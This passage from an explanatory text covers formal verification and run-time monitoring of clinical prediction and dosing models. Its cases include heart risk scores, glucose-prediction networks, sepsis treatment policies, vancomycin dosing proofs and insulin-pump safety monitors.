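### Checking three heart risk scores

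GRACE, PURSUIT and TIMI are scores that doctors use to judge the risk of death or a further heart attack in patients with acute coronary disease. Each adds up points for features such as age, blood pressure and changes in the heart tracing. In *Verifiable Artificial Intelligence*, Martins (2020) checked all three with the model checker Spin, a program that explores every state another program can reach.

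The first step was to translate each score by hand into Spin's language. An early translation of GRACE failed for a patient aged 25 because it had no instruction for anyone under 40. The mistake was in the translation, since GRACE itself gives people under 40 no points for age. As with unit errors in testing, a tester has to check whether a counterexample comes from the model or from its translation.

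Martins then wrote two rules for each score. One GRACE rule requires a high-risk result for anyone aged 90 or over with severe heart failure. Spin found no conflicts with the six rules. It needed 235 seconds and about 13 gigabytes of memory for GRACE, and at most 0.04 seconds for each of the other two scores.

This is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence about the scores. The pandemic prevented Martins from consulting a clinician, so the rules came from inspecting the scores, which were therefore expected to pass. Five of the six rules also require only that certain patients be classed as high-risk, so a score that classed every patient as high-risk would satisfy them.

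The TIMI rules show how a formula can differ from the sentence it is meant to express. According to the first sentence, patients under 65 need four of six risk factors to count as high-risk. The formula requires only that four factors be enough, so a score for which two were enough would also satisfy it. The second sentence concerns patients aged 65 or older, but the printed formula has "age<65". This is probably a misprint, because requiring a high-risk result for younger patients with only three factors should have produced a conflict. Spin checks only the formula, so a person has to compare it with the sentence.

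Spin works by trying combinations of values, and the number of combinations grows quickly as the steps between values get smaller. Martins used steps of 10 years for age, 10 mmHg for blood pressure, 10 beats per minute for heart rate and 0.1 mg/dL for creatinine. With GRACE's four other inputs, these gave about 5.7 million combinations. Steps of 1 year, 1 mmHg and 1 beat per minute would give about 4.7 billion, which would take more than two days to check at the same speed.

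A points table can be checked in coarse steps, as long as the steps don't skip a band. GRACE gives the same 15 points to everyone aged 40 to 49, so checking one age in that band covers all ten. A neural network's output can change between any two input values, so checking it in steps would prove nothing about the patients in between.

Another way to limit the work is to check only small changes to one patient's values. In *Online Verification through Model Checking of Medical Critical Intelligent Systems*, Martins, Barbosa and colleagues ran Spin each time GRACE scored a patient. They checked whether the risk class could change if age differed by up to four years, heart rate by five beats per minute, systolic pressure by three mmHg and creatinine by 0.1 mg/dL. Each check took about 0.03 seconds.

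Of 460 hospital patients, 76 were close enough to a boundary between risk classes for their class to change. GRACE classified 46% of these patients correctly, compared with 57% of the others, but the group is small enough that the difference could be due to chance. A doctor may still want to know that a slightly different blood pressure reading would have put the patient in another class.

### Turning a tree ensemble into a formula

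Each tree in an XGBoost model, such as the one for bladder cancer, is a set of nested if-then-else statements, which a solver can work with directly. The clearest worked example comes from outside medicine. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* concerns models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways, usually towards a river bank or similar drop. The data cover 7,291 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand. The models use four inputs: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest drop, slope and strength of shaking.

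One specification is that the model should never predict sliding where the groundwater is more than 5 metres down. The study first illustrates the check on a model with only two trees. This model predicts sliding if the sum of the two trees' outputs is above zero.

```
tree 1 = if depth < 2.5
           then (if shaking < 0.42 then  0.3 else 0.5)
           else (if shaking < 0.42 then -0.1 else 0.05)

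tree 2 = if distance < 1.0 then 0.2 else -0.3
```

The solver looks for a site with a depth above 5 and a sum above zero:

1. A depth above 5 is also above 2.5, so tree 1 can only give −0.1 or 0.05.
2. Tree 2 can give 0.2 or −0.3.
3. The possible sums are 0.1, −0.4, 0.25 and −0.25, and two of these are above zero.
4. The solver returns a site that produces one of them, such as a depth of 5.5 metres, a distance of 0.5 kilometres and shaking of 0.45 g. The model has broken the specification.

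The full model had 100 trees with 2,380 end points in total. It violated all four of the study's specifications, and the solver found each counterexample within a second. The method isn't specific to earthquakes, so a developer could use it on a tree-based model of patient risk, with inputs such as lactate and age instead of groundwater and shaking.

The study also compared the solver with brute-force testing on another specification, that the model should not predict sliding at weakly shaken sites more than 2.5 kilometres from a drop. Testing a grid of 200 values for each input, or 1.6 billion sites in all, took 184 seconds and found no violations. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations were on almost flat ground between 2.500 and 2.505 kilometres from a drop, a strip only 5 metres wide that fell between the grid points.

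A violation this narrow may never affect a real site, and only four of the 7,291 sites met the specification's conditions. Solvers stop at the first counterexample unless the developer asks for the worst one, so a single result gives little idea of how serious the problem is. For the groundwater specification, the model gave a 91% chance of sliding at a site where the groundwater was 5.65 metres down, but the solver returned a site where it was 5.001 metres down and the chance was 52%, which looks like a rounding problem.

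Proving monotonicity takes longer because the solver has to compare two copies of the model. For one version of the model, the direct proof took 480 seconds. The study found a shortcut that took 0.6 seconds, in which the solver checks the trees one by one. This works because the model adds the trees' outputs together, so if none of the 100 outputs ever falls as the shaking gets stronger, the total can't fall either.

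The shortcut can prove monotonicity but cannot refute it. Suppose one tree's output falls by 0.1 at a certain level of shaking while another's rises by 0.3. The first tree fails its check, but their combined output rises by 0.2. A developer who finds a failing tree still has to check the whole model.

### Risk that always rises may still be too low

A model can satisfy monotonicity and still give the wrong answer in a clear-cut case, because monotonicity constrains only the direction in which the predicted risk changes, not its level. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk at a potassium of 5.5 mmol/L, 3% at 6.5 and 4% at 7.5, and the alert threshold is 10%. The risk rises with potassium, as it should, but the model triggers no alert at 7.5, which is an emergency.

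This problem occurred in the earthquake study, which retrained the XGBoost model with monotonic constraints so that deeper groundwater could never raise the predicted risk. The solver proved that the risk now never fell as the shaking got stronger. But the model still predicted sliding at a site with groundwater 5.014 metres deep, because the site was only 11 metres from a drop. The deep groundwater did not lower the risk enough to outweigh the short distance. A different type of model, with constraints on all four inputs, still narrowly broke the groundwater rule, giving a 50.3% chance of sliding at 5.003 metres.

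A developer who cares about a threshold therefore has to specify it separately. Monotonicity makes the threshold easier to check. If predicted risk never falls as potassium rises, and the alert goes off for every patient with a potassium of exactly 7.5, it must also go off at every higher value, so the solver only has to consider patients at 7.5.

### Does more insulin lower the predicted glucose?

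The most detailed medical example concerns the artificial pancreas, a linked glucose sensor and insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. Software predicts the person's glucose and sets the insulin dose accordingly. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) checked whether neural networks that predict glucose had learned that insulin lowers it. If a network had learned the opposite, the pump might respond to low glucose by giving more insulin, which could cause a coma or death. The pump can't undo an overdose, because it has no drug that raises glucose.

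Each network takes the glucose readings and insulin doses from the past 30 minutes, at five-minute intervals, and predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead. The researchers trained three networks on sensor and pump records from a clinical trial and compared their predictions with a guess that glucose will stay the same.

| Model | Design | Error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Can more insulin raise the prediction? |
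|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | Two layers of eight neurons | 46 | 63% | Yes |
| Network 2 | Separate first-layer neurons for glucose and insulin | 47 | 62% | Yes |
| Network 3 | As network 2, with restrictions on the weights | 46 | 61% | No |
| Simple guess | Repeats the latest reading | 56 | 58% | No |

The three networks' root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight, are 46, 47 and 46 mg/dL. A reader could not tell from these errors that two of the networks have insulin's effect backwards for some inputs and the third does not.

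To find this out, Kushner and colleagues compared two copies of each network:

1. Both copies receive the same glucose readings and the same insulin doses, except at one of the seven time points. There the second copy receives up to 0.1 units more insulin.
2. Subtracting the first prediction from the second gives the effect of the extra insulin.
3. The inputs must stay within a plausible domain. Glucose is between 40 and 400 mg/dL and changes by no more than 25 between readings. The insulin dose under test is between 0 and 5 units, and each of the others is at most 0.1.
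4. A solver finds the largest effect that any inputs in this domain can produce. If it is zero or less, extra insulin at that time point never raises the prediction. If it is above zero, the inputs that produced it are a counterexample.
5. The researchers repeat this for the other six time points.

Because the solver looks for the largest effect, it returns the worst counterexample instead of the first it comes across.

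### How the solver handles a neural network

Step 4 is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. Each neuron in these networks calculates a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The solver uses whole-number variables to represent whether each neuron is on (1) or off (0). Once every neuron's setting is fixed, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs, and finding the largest value of that sum is easy.

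A made-up network with a single neuron shows how this works:

predicted glucose = 120 − 50 × insulin + 200 × max(0, insulin − 0.3)

The neuron, max(0, insulin − 0.3), turns on when insulin exceeds 0.3 units. Suppose the second copy receives exactly 0.1 units more than the first.

| Neuron in first copy | Neuron in second copy | Insulin in first copy | Effect of 0.1 extra units |
|---|---|---|---|
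| Off | Off | Up to 0.2 | −5 |
| Off | On | 0.2 to 0.3 | Between −5 and +15 |
| On | On | Above 0.3 | +15 |
| On | Off | Impossible | |

The largest effect is +15 mg/dL, so this network breaks the expectation. A tester who tried only doses below 0.2 units would have seen the prediction fall every time.

Network 1 has 16 such neurons, so two copies have 32, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of settings. The solver rules out most of these in large groups, much as the table rules out "on, off" without any calculation. Urban and Miné note that verifying networks with neurons of this kind is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to stay fast as the networks grow.

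### A counterexample from real glucose readings

In networks 1 and 2, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the predicted glucose by about 25 mg/dL. But the first counterexample that Kushner and colleagues give is hard to believe. The glucose readings go from 176 to 151, back to 176, to 151 again, and then steadily down to 77. Each change is within the limit of 25 mg/dL, but real glucose seldom zigzags like this.

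They therefore ran the check again using 10,800 real sequences of glucose readings from the trial. The solver could still choose the insulin doses, but not the glucose values. The worst violations were almost as large as before. This is one of them, from network 2:

| Minutes before now | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Predicted glucose in 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
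| Insulin (units), first copy | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 |
| Insulin (units), second copy | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 |

A person with a glucose of 43 mg/dL is dangerously low and needs sugar. The network predicts that this person's glucose will rise to 181.4 mg/dL within the hour, and that it would rise to 207.7 mg/dL if they had received 0.1 units more insulin 15 minutes ago.

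Kushner and colleagues conclude that the violations are not edge cases, but their results only partly support this. They show that real glucose readings can lead to large violations, but the paper gives the worst cases and not how many sequences had one. The insulin doses also came from the solver, so nobody knows how often a real patient would have such a combination of readings and doses.

The likely cause is that people with diabetes take a large dose of insulin just before eating, and the meal raises their glucose before the insulin takes effect. The networks receive the insulin doses but no information about meals, so they can learn to predict that insulin raises glucose. The researchers removed sequences with a meal recorded between the inputs and the predicted reading, but earlier or unrecorded meals could still have had this effect.

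The violations fit this explanation. They were smallest when glucose was between 180 and 300 mg/dL, where people often take insulin without eating to correct a high reading, and much larger at normal and low glucose levels. Low readings, between 40 and 70, made up only 6% of the training data, so the networks had few examples from the range where a mistake is most dangerous.

### Why the third network passed

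Network 3 passed because the researchers restricted the signs of its weights during training. Weights from the insulin inputs to the first layer could not be positive, and weights in the later layers could not be negative. Whenever training pushed a weight past its limit, the software reset it to zero.

With these restrictions, extra insulin can never raise the prediction. More insulin lowers the weighted sum in each insulin neuron or leaves it unchanged. The neuron outputs the larger of zero and that sum, so its output can't rise. The later layers multiply these outputs by weights that are zero or positive and add them up, so the prediction can't rise either. This argument holds for any glucose readings and any doses, including those outside the plausible domain. The solver's results were consistent with it.

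The proof covers only the direction of the effect. A network that ignored insulin would also pass, just as the constrained bladder cancer model passed while ignoring tumour stage. Network 3 reacted less strongly to insulin than the other two. If a network underestimates how far insulin lowers glucose, a pump that relies on it may give too much insulin. A developer would need a second specification for the size of the fall in glucose, and a separate proof that repeated doses stay safe over time.

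### Choosing the domain

The glucose study also shows how hard it is to describe a plausible patient with simple limits. The limits allowed the zigzag, which hardly ever happens, but excluded a sequence that did happen. In the counterexample with real readings, glucose drops from 72 to 43 mg/dL in the last five minutes, which is a fall of 29 and exceeds the limit of 25. The drop might be a sensor fault, but the pump's software would still receive the reading. A proof based on the original limits would not have covered this sequence.

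The limits also affect how serious a violation appears. When the researchers reduced the largest allowed change between readings from 25 to 15 mg/dL, the worst violation in network 2 shrank by about 15 mg/dL. Raising the maximum insulin dose to 10 units made no difference, because the worst violations occurred at small doses.

If a developer is unsure where to set the limits, a wide domain is safer for a proof, because a specification that holds for both plausible and implausible patients holds for all the plausible ones. But if the check fails, the counterexample may be a patient who could never exist. The developer can then narrow the domain or fix some inputs to real values, as Kushner and colleagues did. Fixing inputs weakens the guarantee, though. Even if network 2 had passed on all 10,800 real sequences, the next patient's readings could still have produced a violation.

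### How large a model can solvers handle?

Network 1 has only about 200 weights and other adjustable parameters. Many clinical models are far larger, so the usefulness of formal verification depends on how large a model solvers can handle. Solvers have improved a great deal. According to Urban and Miné, the first published method handled a network with three hidden neurons. A later solver, Reluplex, could verify aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, but it took several hours, and more than two days in one case.

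An annual contest measures how well neural network verification programs currently perform. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams competed that year on 25 sets of problems. According to Ladner and colleagues, eleven teams entered 13 tools in 2026, when the contest had 30 sets containing 3,618 problems. The problems still include the same collision-avoidance networks, but the tools now get 116 seconds per problem. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters.

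The 138-million-parameter network classifies images, and its specifications cover only small changes to the pixels of one image, which is like proving that a risk score is stable around one patient. Its size is therefore little guide to what can be proved for every patient. Specifications that must hold everywhere are usually harder to prove, and the networks are smaller. In one set of control problems, where proofs must cover every possible state of the system, the networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

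The problems most like the lactate rule are 50 monotonicity checks on the collision-avoidance networks, which have about 13,000 parameters and five inputs. None of the 30 sets involves predicting a patient's risk. Current tools can probably verify a small neural network with a handful of clinical inputs, but the contest gives less reason to expect this for one with 50 inputs and a wide domain.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, first calculates rough upper and lower bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller parts and calculates tighter bounds for each. Simple bounds are especially loose when the tool compares two copies of a model. If both predictions lie between 60 and 300 mg/dL, a tool that doesn't use the fact that the copies share nearly all their inputs can show only that the difference lies between −240 and +240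 mg/dL. Splitting the domain helps, but a wide domain with many inputs may need an enormous number of parts.

Even the best tools sometimes run out of time. One contestant gave α,β-CROWN 60,000 problems on image networks trained to make guarantees possible, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. It failed to finish 2,994 of them (5%), including 14% of the problems for one network. A timeout is neither a pass nor a failure, so developers should list timeouts separately when they report verification results.

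The difficulty of a proof depends on the type of model as well as its size. In the earthquake study, most checks of tree ensembles took seconds, but one check of a more complex additive model with the same four inputs took 22 minutes. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify. For this reason, the two image transformers in one set of contest problems were deliberately made shallow and narrow, with about 70,000 parameters each. Large language models have billions of parameters, so proofs that cover every note such a model might read are not yet feasible.

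### Can the proof itself be wrong?

A solver can have bugs, so the contest gives a tool 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Some of the contest's problems have known answers. For others, the α,β-CROWN team, which also competed, hid counterexamples in places that common search methods rarely reach. One of the 13 tools reports that a specification holds when an extensive search finds no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months. Tools built this way may make verification cheaper for hospitals and developers, but they also make it more important to check the tools independently.

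Counterexamples are easy to check, because anyone can run the model on the patient the solver found. The earthquake study checked every counterexample this way. Proofs are harder to check. Most solvers also reason about exact numbers, whereas the computer running the model rounds its results at every step. Urban and Miné point out that a proof about exact numbers may therefore not hold for the rounded calculation. The rounding error is usually tiny, so a developer can allow for it by proving a slightly stricter specification than the hospital needs, such as a maximum risk of 29.9% instead of 30%.

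A proof also applies only to the exact model that the solver checked. If the hospital retrains the model on newer records, the weights change and the developer has to run the solver again.

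## How are treatment recommendations checked over a course of care?

When a doctor follows a system's recommendation, the patient's condition changes, and the system bases its next recommendation on the new condition. A check therefore has to cover a whole sequence of recommendations. For example, a system might recommend a litre of fluid every four hours. Each litre is an ordinary amount, but after two days the patient would have received 12 litres, enough to cause dangerous swelling and fluid in the lungs.

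Some expectations make sense only for a sequence. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, and stopping one abruptly can make the pressure collapse. A recommendation of zero might be an abrupt stop or the end of a gradual one, depending on the dose before it. If d(t) is the dose in one four-hour period and d(t+1) is the dose in the next, a specification might be:

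d(t+1) ≥ d(t) / 2 whenever d(t) > 0.1 µg/kg/min

The system could then cut the dose by no more than half each time, and could stop the drug only once the dose was low. Clinicians would have to choose both limits.

### Four hazards in sepsis care

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system for sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors use fluids and vasopressors to treat the low blood pressure that sepsis causes, but they disagree about the right balance between the two. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system works. The system's developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive care patients, which they divided into four-hour blocks. For each block, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. The original reward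 was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, examined whether the system's recommendations were safe. They used published research and several rounds of expert opinion to define four situations in which a patient was probably getting too little or too much of either treatment. They took this approach because they had no expert consensus on sepsis treatment and no realistic simulator in which to look for the limits of safety.

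| Situation (pressures in mmHg) | Unsafe choice | Times the situation arose | Times clinicians made the unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Mean arterial pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
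| Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and more than 10 litres of fluid retained | The highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to whether a patient needs more fluid.

Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made one of the unsafe choices 21,489 times (2.2%). The AI Clinician recommended such a choice 20,079 times (2.0%), or 6.6% less often. The difference was statistically significant for every hazard except the rarest, which had 661 cases. The clinicians' counts in the table add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total, possibly because some decisions fit two hazards or because the total contains an error.

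Many of these choices may not have been mistakes. Clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients with a low lactate and little organ failure, perhaps because they judged these patients could tolerate it. The data probably also included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. Other patients, such as some with bleeding around the brain, need unusually high blood pressure.

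The thresholds are also debatable. Leaving a patient untreated at a mean blood pressure of 60 mmHg did not count as a hazard, although doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean above 65, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds and found the same overall pattern.

### Retraining removed few of the unsafe recommendations

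Festor and colleagues then changed the reward to subtract 30 points for every unsafe choice, a figure they found by trial and error, and retrained the system. The retrained version made 18,929 unsafe recommendations (1.9%), 12% fewer than the clinicians and 6% fewer than the original system. It suggested low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly treating low blood pressure that the original would have left untreated.

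Most of the unsafe recommendations therefore remained. A penalty makes a choice less attractive but does not forbid it. The 750 states may also be too coarse, since patients in the same state can have blood pressures on either side of a threshold. Software that blocked the four choices outright would have removed every violation, but it would also have denied those choices to patients with a good reason for unusual treatment.

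The researchers also used the records to estimate how much reward each way of treating patients would earn. The median estimate was 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for clinicians. The new reward subtracts penalties that the old one did not, so the drop from 99.5 to 90 does not mean that more patients would die. The lead over clinicians is weak evidence of benefit, because the system did not choose the treatment of any patient in the records. The counts of unsafe choices are further weakened because they come from the data used to train the system.

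### Recorded patients had been treated by someone else

Festor and colleagues tested each recommendation on a patient whose condition reflected earlier decisions by human clinicians. If the AI Clinician had chosen the doses from the start, patients would have reached different states. It might have treated falling blood pressure sooner, so that fewer patients' pressure dropped below 55 mmHg, or given so much vasopressor that more patients' pressure rose above 95 mmHg. The study therefore measures how often the system makes an unsafe choice in situations that clinicians created, but not how often a patient under the system's care would face one. None of the four hazards is defined by a change between consecutive doses, so a system that stopped vasopressors abruptly could also pass.

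A model of how patients move between states can be used to study the whole course of treatment. Once the treatment for every state is fixed, the records give the chance of each possible next state, and a program can calculate the probability of any outcome. Suppose that every four hours, 60% of patients in shock remain in shock, 30% recover and 10% die. If p is the chance that a patient in shock eventually dies of it, then p = 0.1 + 0.6p, so p is 25%. This calculation covers stays of any length, and it shows that a requirement that p be at most 20% would not be met.

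*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applied this approach to a sepsis benchmark built from about 17,000 patient records. The software keeps the calculation manageable by including only the states that patients can reach under the treatment policy being checked. It also identifies which inputs drive the policy's decisions. The policy that Gross trained relied mainly on the doses a patient had already received, and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. Standard evaluation had not revealed this. However, the accuracy of the probabilities is limited by the quality of the benchmark, and the treatment paradox can distort them as it distorts risk models.

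### A single-dose rule that keeps every later dose safe

Vancomycert, the vancomycin system that Sirman and colleagues built, aims for a guarantee instead of a probability. A neural network chooses a dose every 12 hours, and the guarantee has to hold however long treatment lasts. The drug's concentration in the blood t hours after a dose D is:

C(D, t) = D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

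Here kₐ is the rate at which the drug enters the blood, kₑ is the rate at which the body removes it, and V is the volume it spreads through. The concentration rises while the drug is being absorbed, peaks after ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ) hours, and then falls. The total concentration is the sum of the contributions from all doses so far.

In a made-up patient with kₐ = 1 per hour, kₑ = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the concentration after a 1,000 mg dose peaks at 15.5 mg/L after 2.6 hours and falls to 6.7 mg/L after 12 hours. Sirman and colleagues leave the safe limit for the user to set. If it is 20 mg/L, a single dose of 1,291 mg would peak just below the limit, but a second such dose 12 hours later would raise the concentration to nearly 27 mg/L. A fixed maximum for each dose is therefore not enough to keep repeated doses safe.

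The single-dose rule avoids this by counting c, the concentration just before the dose:

c + peak rise from this dose ≤ safe limit

For the made-up patient, a network that always gave the largest permitted dose would give the following:

| Time | Concentration before the dose | Room below the limit | Largest permitted dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 0 mg/L | 20 mg/L | 1,291 mg |
| 12 hours | 8.6 mg/L | 11.4 mg/L | 733 mg |
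| 24 hours | 7.5 mg/L | 12.5 mg/L | 806 mg |

The rule is slightly conservative because it doesn't account for the old drug that is removed while the new dose is being absorbed. The actual peak concentration after the second dose is 18.2 mg/L.

The proof that this rule is enough for any number of doses works by induction:

1. The first dose cannot exceed the limit, because the rule allows for its peak.
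2. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit until the next dose is due.
3. From then on, the amount left from earlier doses can only fall. This requires the gap between doses to be at least as long as a dose takes to peak, which in the example is 12 hours against 2.6.
4. The new dose adds at most its peak rise, and the rule has left room for that.
5. The concentration therefore stays within the limit until the following dose, when the same argument applies again.

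### The verifier checks the network and the proof assistant does the rest

No single program could easily prove all of this. Marabou, the solver that checks the network, needs linear constraints and cannot handle exponential curves or unlimited time. But once kₐ, kₑ and V are fixed, the peak rise is the dose multiplied by a constant. In the example, the rule becomes the linear constraint c + 0.0155 × dose ≤ 20, which Marabou can check for every concentration, temperature, white cell count, age and weight in the plausible domain. The network is small, with two layers of 128 and 64 neurons.

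The researchers handled the curves and the induction in Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof written by people. They proved that any way of choosing doses that obeys the single-dose rule keeps the total within the limit. Vehicle, the specification language, translates the rule for both programs, so nobody has to copy it by hand. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that the Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines.

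This division lets a developer replace the network without redoing the Rocq proof, since only Marabou has to run again. But Rocq accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, which it takes as true without checking. A bug in Marabou or Vehicle could therefore make the whole guarantee false while Rocq still reported a valid proof. Both research groups suggest that solvers could in future supply proofs for a proof assistant to check.

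### The total leaves out drug already in the blood

The safety theorem is stated for patients who start with any concentration up to the safe limit. However, the starting concentration is used only to choose the first dose, and the formula for the total adds up only the doses given by the system. Daggitt and colleagues confirm this in their version of the proof, where the concentration before any doses is always zero.

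This matters from the second dose onwards. Suppose the made-up patient arrives with 15 mg/L in the blood from earlier treatment. The rule allows a further 5 mg/L, so the first dose is at most 322 mg. Twelve hours later, the true total is 6.7 mg/L, with 2.2 mg/L left from that dose and 4.5 mg/L from the earlier treatment. The formula includes only the 2.2 mg/L, so the rule permits a dose of 1,152 mg. The true concentration would then peak at about 23 mg/L, above the limit. The theorem would still hold, because it applies only to the total that the formula calculates.

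The gap looks fixable. A blood test measures all the drug in the blood, including any that was there at the start, so a controller that used the measured value would leave enough room for it. The proof would need an extra term for the starting drug, but the induction should still work because that drug also only falls between doses.

### How far is the proof from a real patient?

The equation describes a drug that patients swallow, but doctors give vancomycin into a vein for infections outside the gut because it barely passes from the gut into the blood. If the made-up patient received 1,291 mg as a two-hour infusion, the concentration would peak at about 23 mg/L instead of 20. The same method could work with an equation for infusions, but the existing proof does not cover infusions.

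The proof also assumes that the patient's constants are known and stay the same. The Rocq part holds for any suitable constants, but Marabou checks the network for one set at a time. Kidney damage from vancomycin would slow the drug's removal. If the made-up patient's kidneys cleared it at half the assumed rate, the first dose of 1,291 mg would peak at 22 mg/L. Sirman and colleagues describe their total as an overestimate because the body removes more drug when the concentration is higher. Their equation already includes this effect, since it removes a constant share of the drug per hour, so the sum is exact, with no extra margin.

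The researchers trained the network on 50 simulated patients whose doses came from a simple set of rules, and they did not evaluate how well it treats infections. The paper presents the work as a case study to show that a network could satisfy the specification. The specification covers only overdose, so a network that gave almost no vancomycin would pass, and the patient could die of the infection. A developer would need a second requirement that the concentration reach an effective level and stay there.

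### Rules that a monitor checks during treatment

A proof about treatment depends on a model of the patient's body. A run-time monitor is software that checks actual measurements against a rule while a device is working and can intervene when the measurements violate the rule.

Kushner, Bequette and colleagues, in *Models, Devices, Properties, and Verification of Artificial Pancreas Systems*, consider it unrealistic to hold insulin pumps to the obvious rule that glucose should never fall too low. Insulin takes about 75 minutes to reach its full effect and keeps working for three to five hours, and exercise can lower glucose before the software has time to react. They recommend rules about what the pump does, along with rules about glucose that apply only under stated conditions, such as limits on the size and timing of meals.

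One of their examples is that when glucose falls below 70 mg/dL, the pump must switch off until glucose has risen above 70 and stayed there for at least ten minutes. They write it in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until":

glucose ≤ 70 ⇒ (insulin = 0) until (glucose > 70 throughout the next 10 minutes)

The formula is slightly weaker than the sentence, as these readings show:

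| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 74 | 68 | 71 | 69 | 72 | 75 | 78 |

The pump switches off at minute 5. The reading of 71 at minute 10 doesn't count, because glucose drops again. According to the sentence, insulin can restart at minute 30, after ten minutes above 70, while the formula allows it at minute 20, when those ten minutes begin. The next two readings aren't available at minute 20, so in practice the pump has to wait until minute 30, which satisfies both versions.

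A monitor can also report how close a patient is to breaking a rule. If glucose must stay above 70, a reading of 74 has a margin of 4 and a reading of 62 has a margin of −8. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (2026) proposes using these margins to rank alerts by severity. Its notation cannot express some common instructions, such as a required number of measurements per day, so the monitor counts these separately.

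### Preventing one danger can cause another

A monitor that intervenes too often can do harm. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a simple rule that blocked insulin at certain glucose levels. The rule cut low-glucose events from 12.43% to 1.83% for one dosing algorithm, but raised high-glucose events from 1.99% to 14.17% for another. A monitor that predicted future glucose levels avoided much of this overcorrection.

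*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) presents 12 temporal rules based on glucose, its direction of change and the insulin still active in the body. One rule forbids the pump from increasing insulin when glucose is below target and falling and plenty of insulin is still active. The researchers learned the thresholds separately for each simulated patient, then introduced faults into the pump software and counted the hazards that each monitor prevented and caused.

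| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal rules | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Prediction from a glucose equation | 4.3% | 123 |

The simulated patients neither ate nor exercised, which made the monitor's task easier than it would be in daily life.

### Ninety days with one insulin user

*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a monitor in daily use. The insulin delivery system compares the change in a person's glucose with the change expected from the insulin given. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than expected, the system stops delivering insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, it alerts the user and hands over control of dosing.

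One person with type 1 diabetes used the full system, and over 90 days the rule was violated 9.0% of the time. Forty-nine violations lasted at least 30 minutes, but the longest lasted 65 minutes, so the system never had to hand over control. The researchers reviewed the most recent week with the user and found that exercise had caused all five of that week's long violations. The software was working as intended, and the monitor had detected that the person's body was temporarily more sensitive to insulin than the calculation assumed.

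A second rule limits how much more insulin the neural network that chooses the doses can give than a simple, cautious dosing formula would. The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply a person needs even without eating, which is three units for someone who needs one unit an hour. Venugopalan and colleagues tested this limit on 21 simulated patients by making the network recommend ten times the correct dose. Without the limit, glucose was dangerously low all the time. With it, glucose stayed in the healthy range 78% of the time, compared with 88% when the network dosed correctly.

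## How are models that read clinical notes tested?

Testers check a model that reads clinical notes the same way they check a risk model. They change the record, run the model again and compare the outputs. Text makes every step harder. The tester has to find each place where the note states a fact, reword it without changing its meaning, and decide whether two written replies give the same advice. The model may also answer the same question differently between runs.

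### Changing a note without changing its meaning

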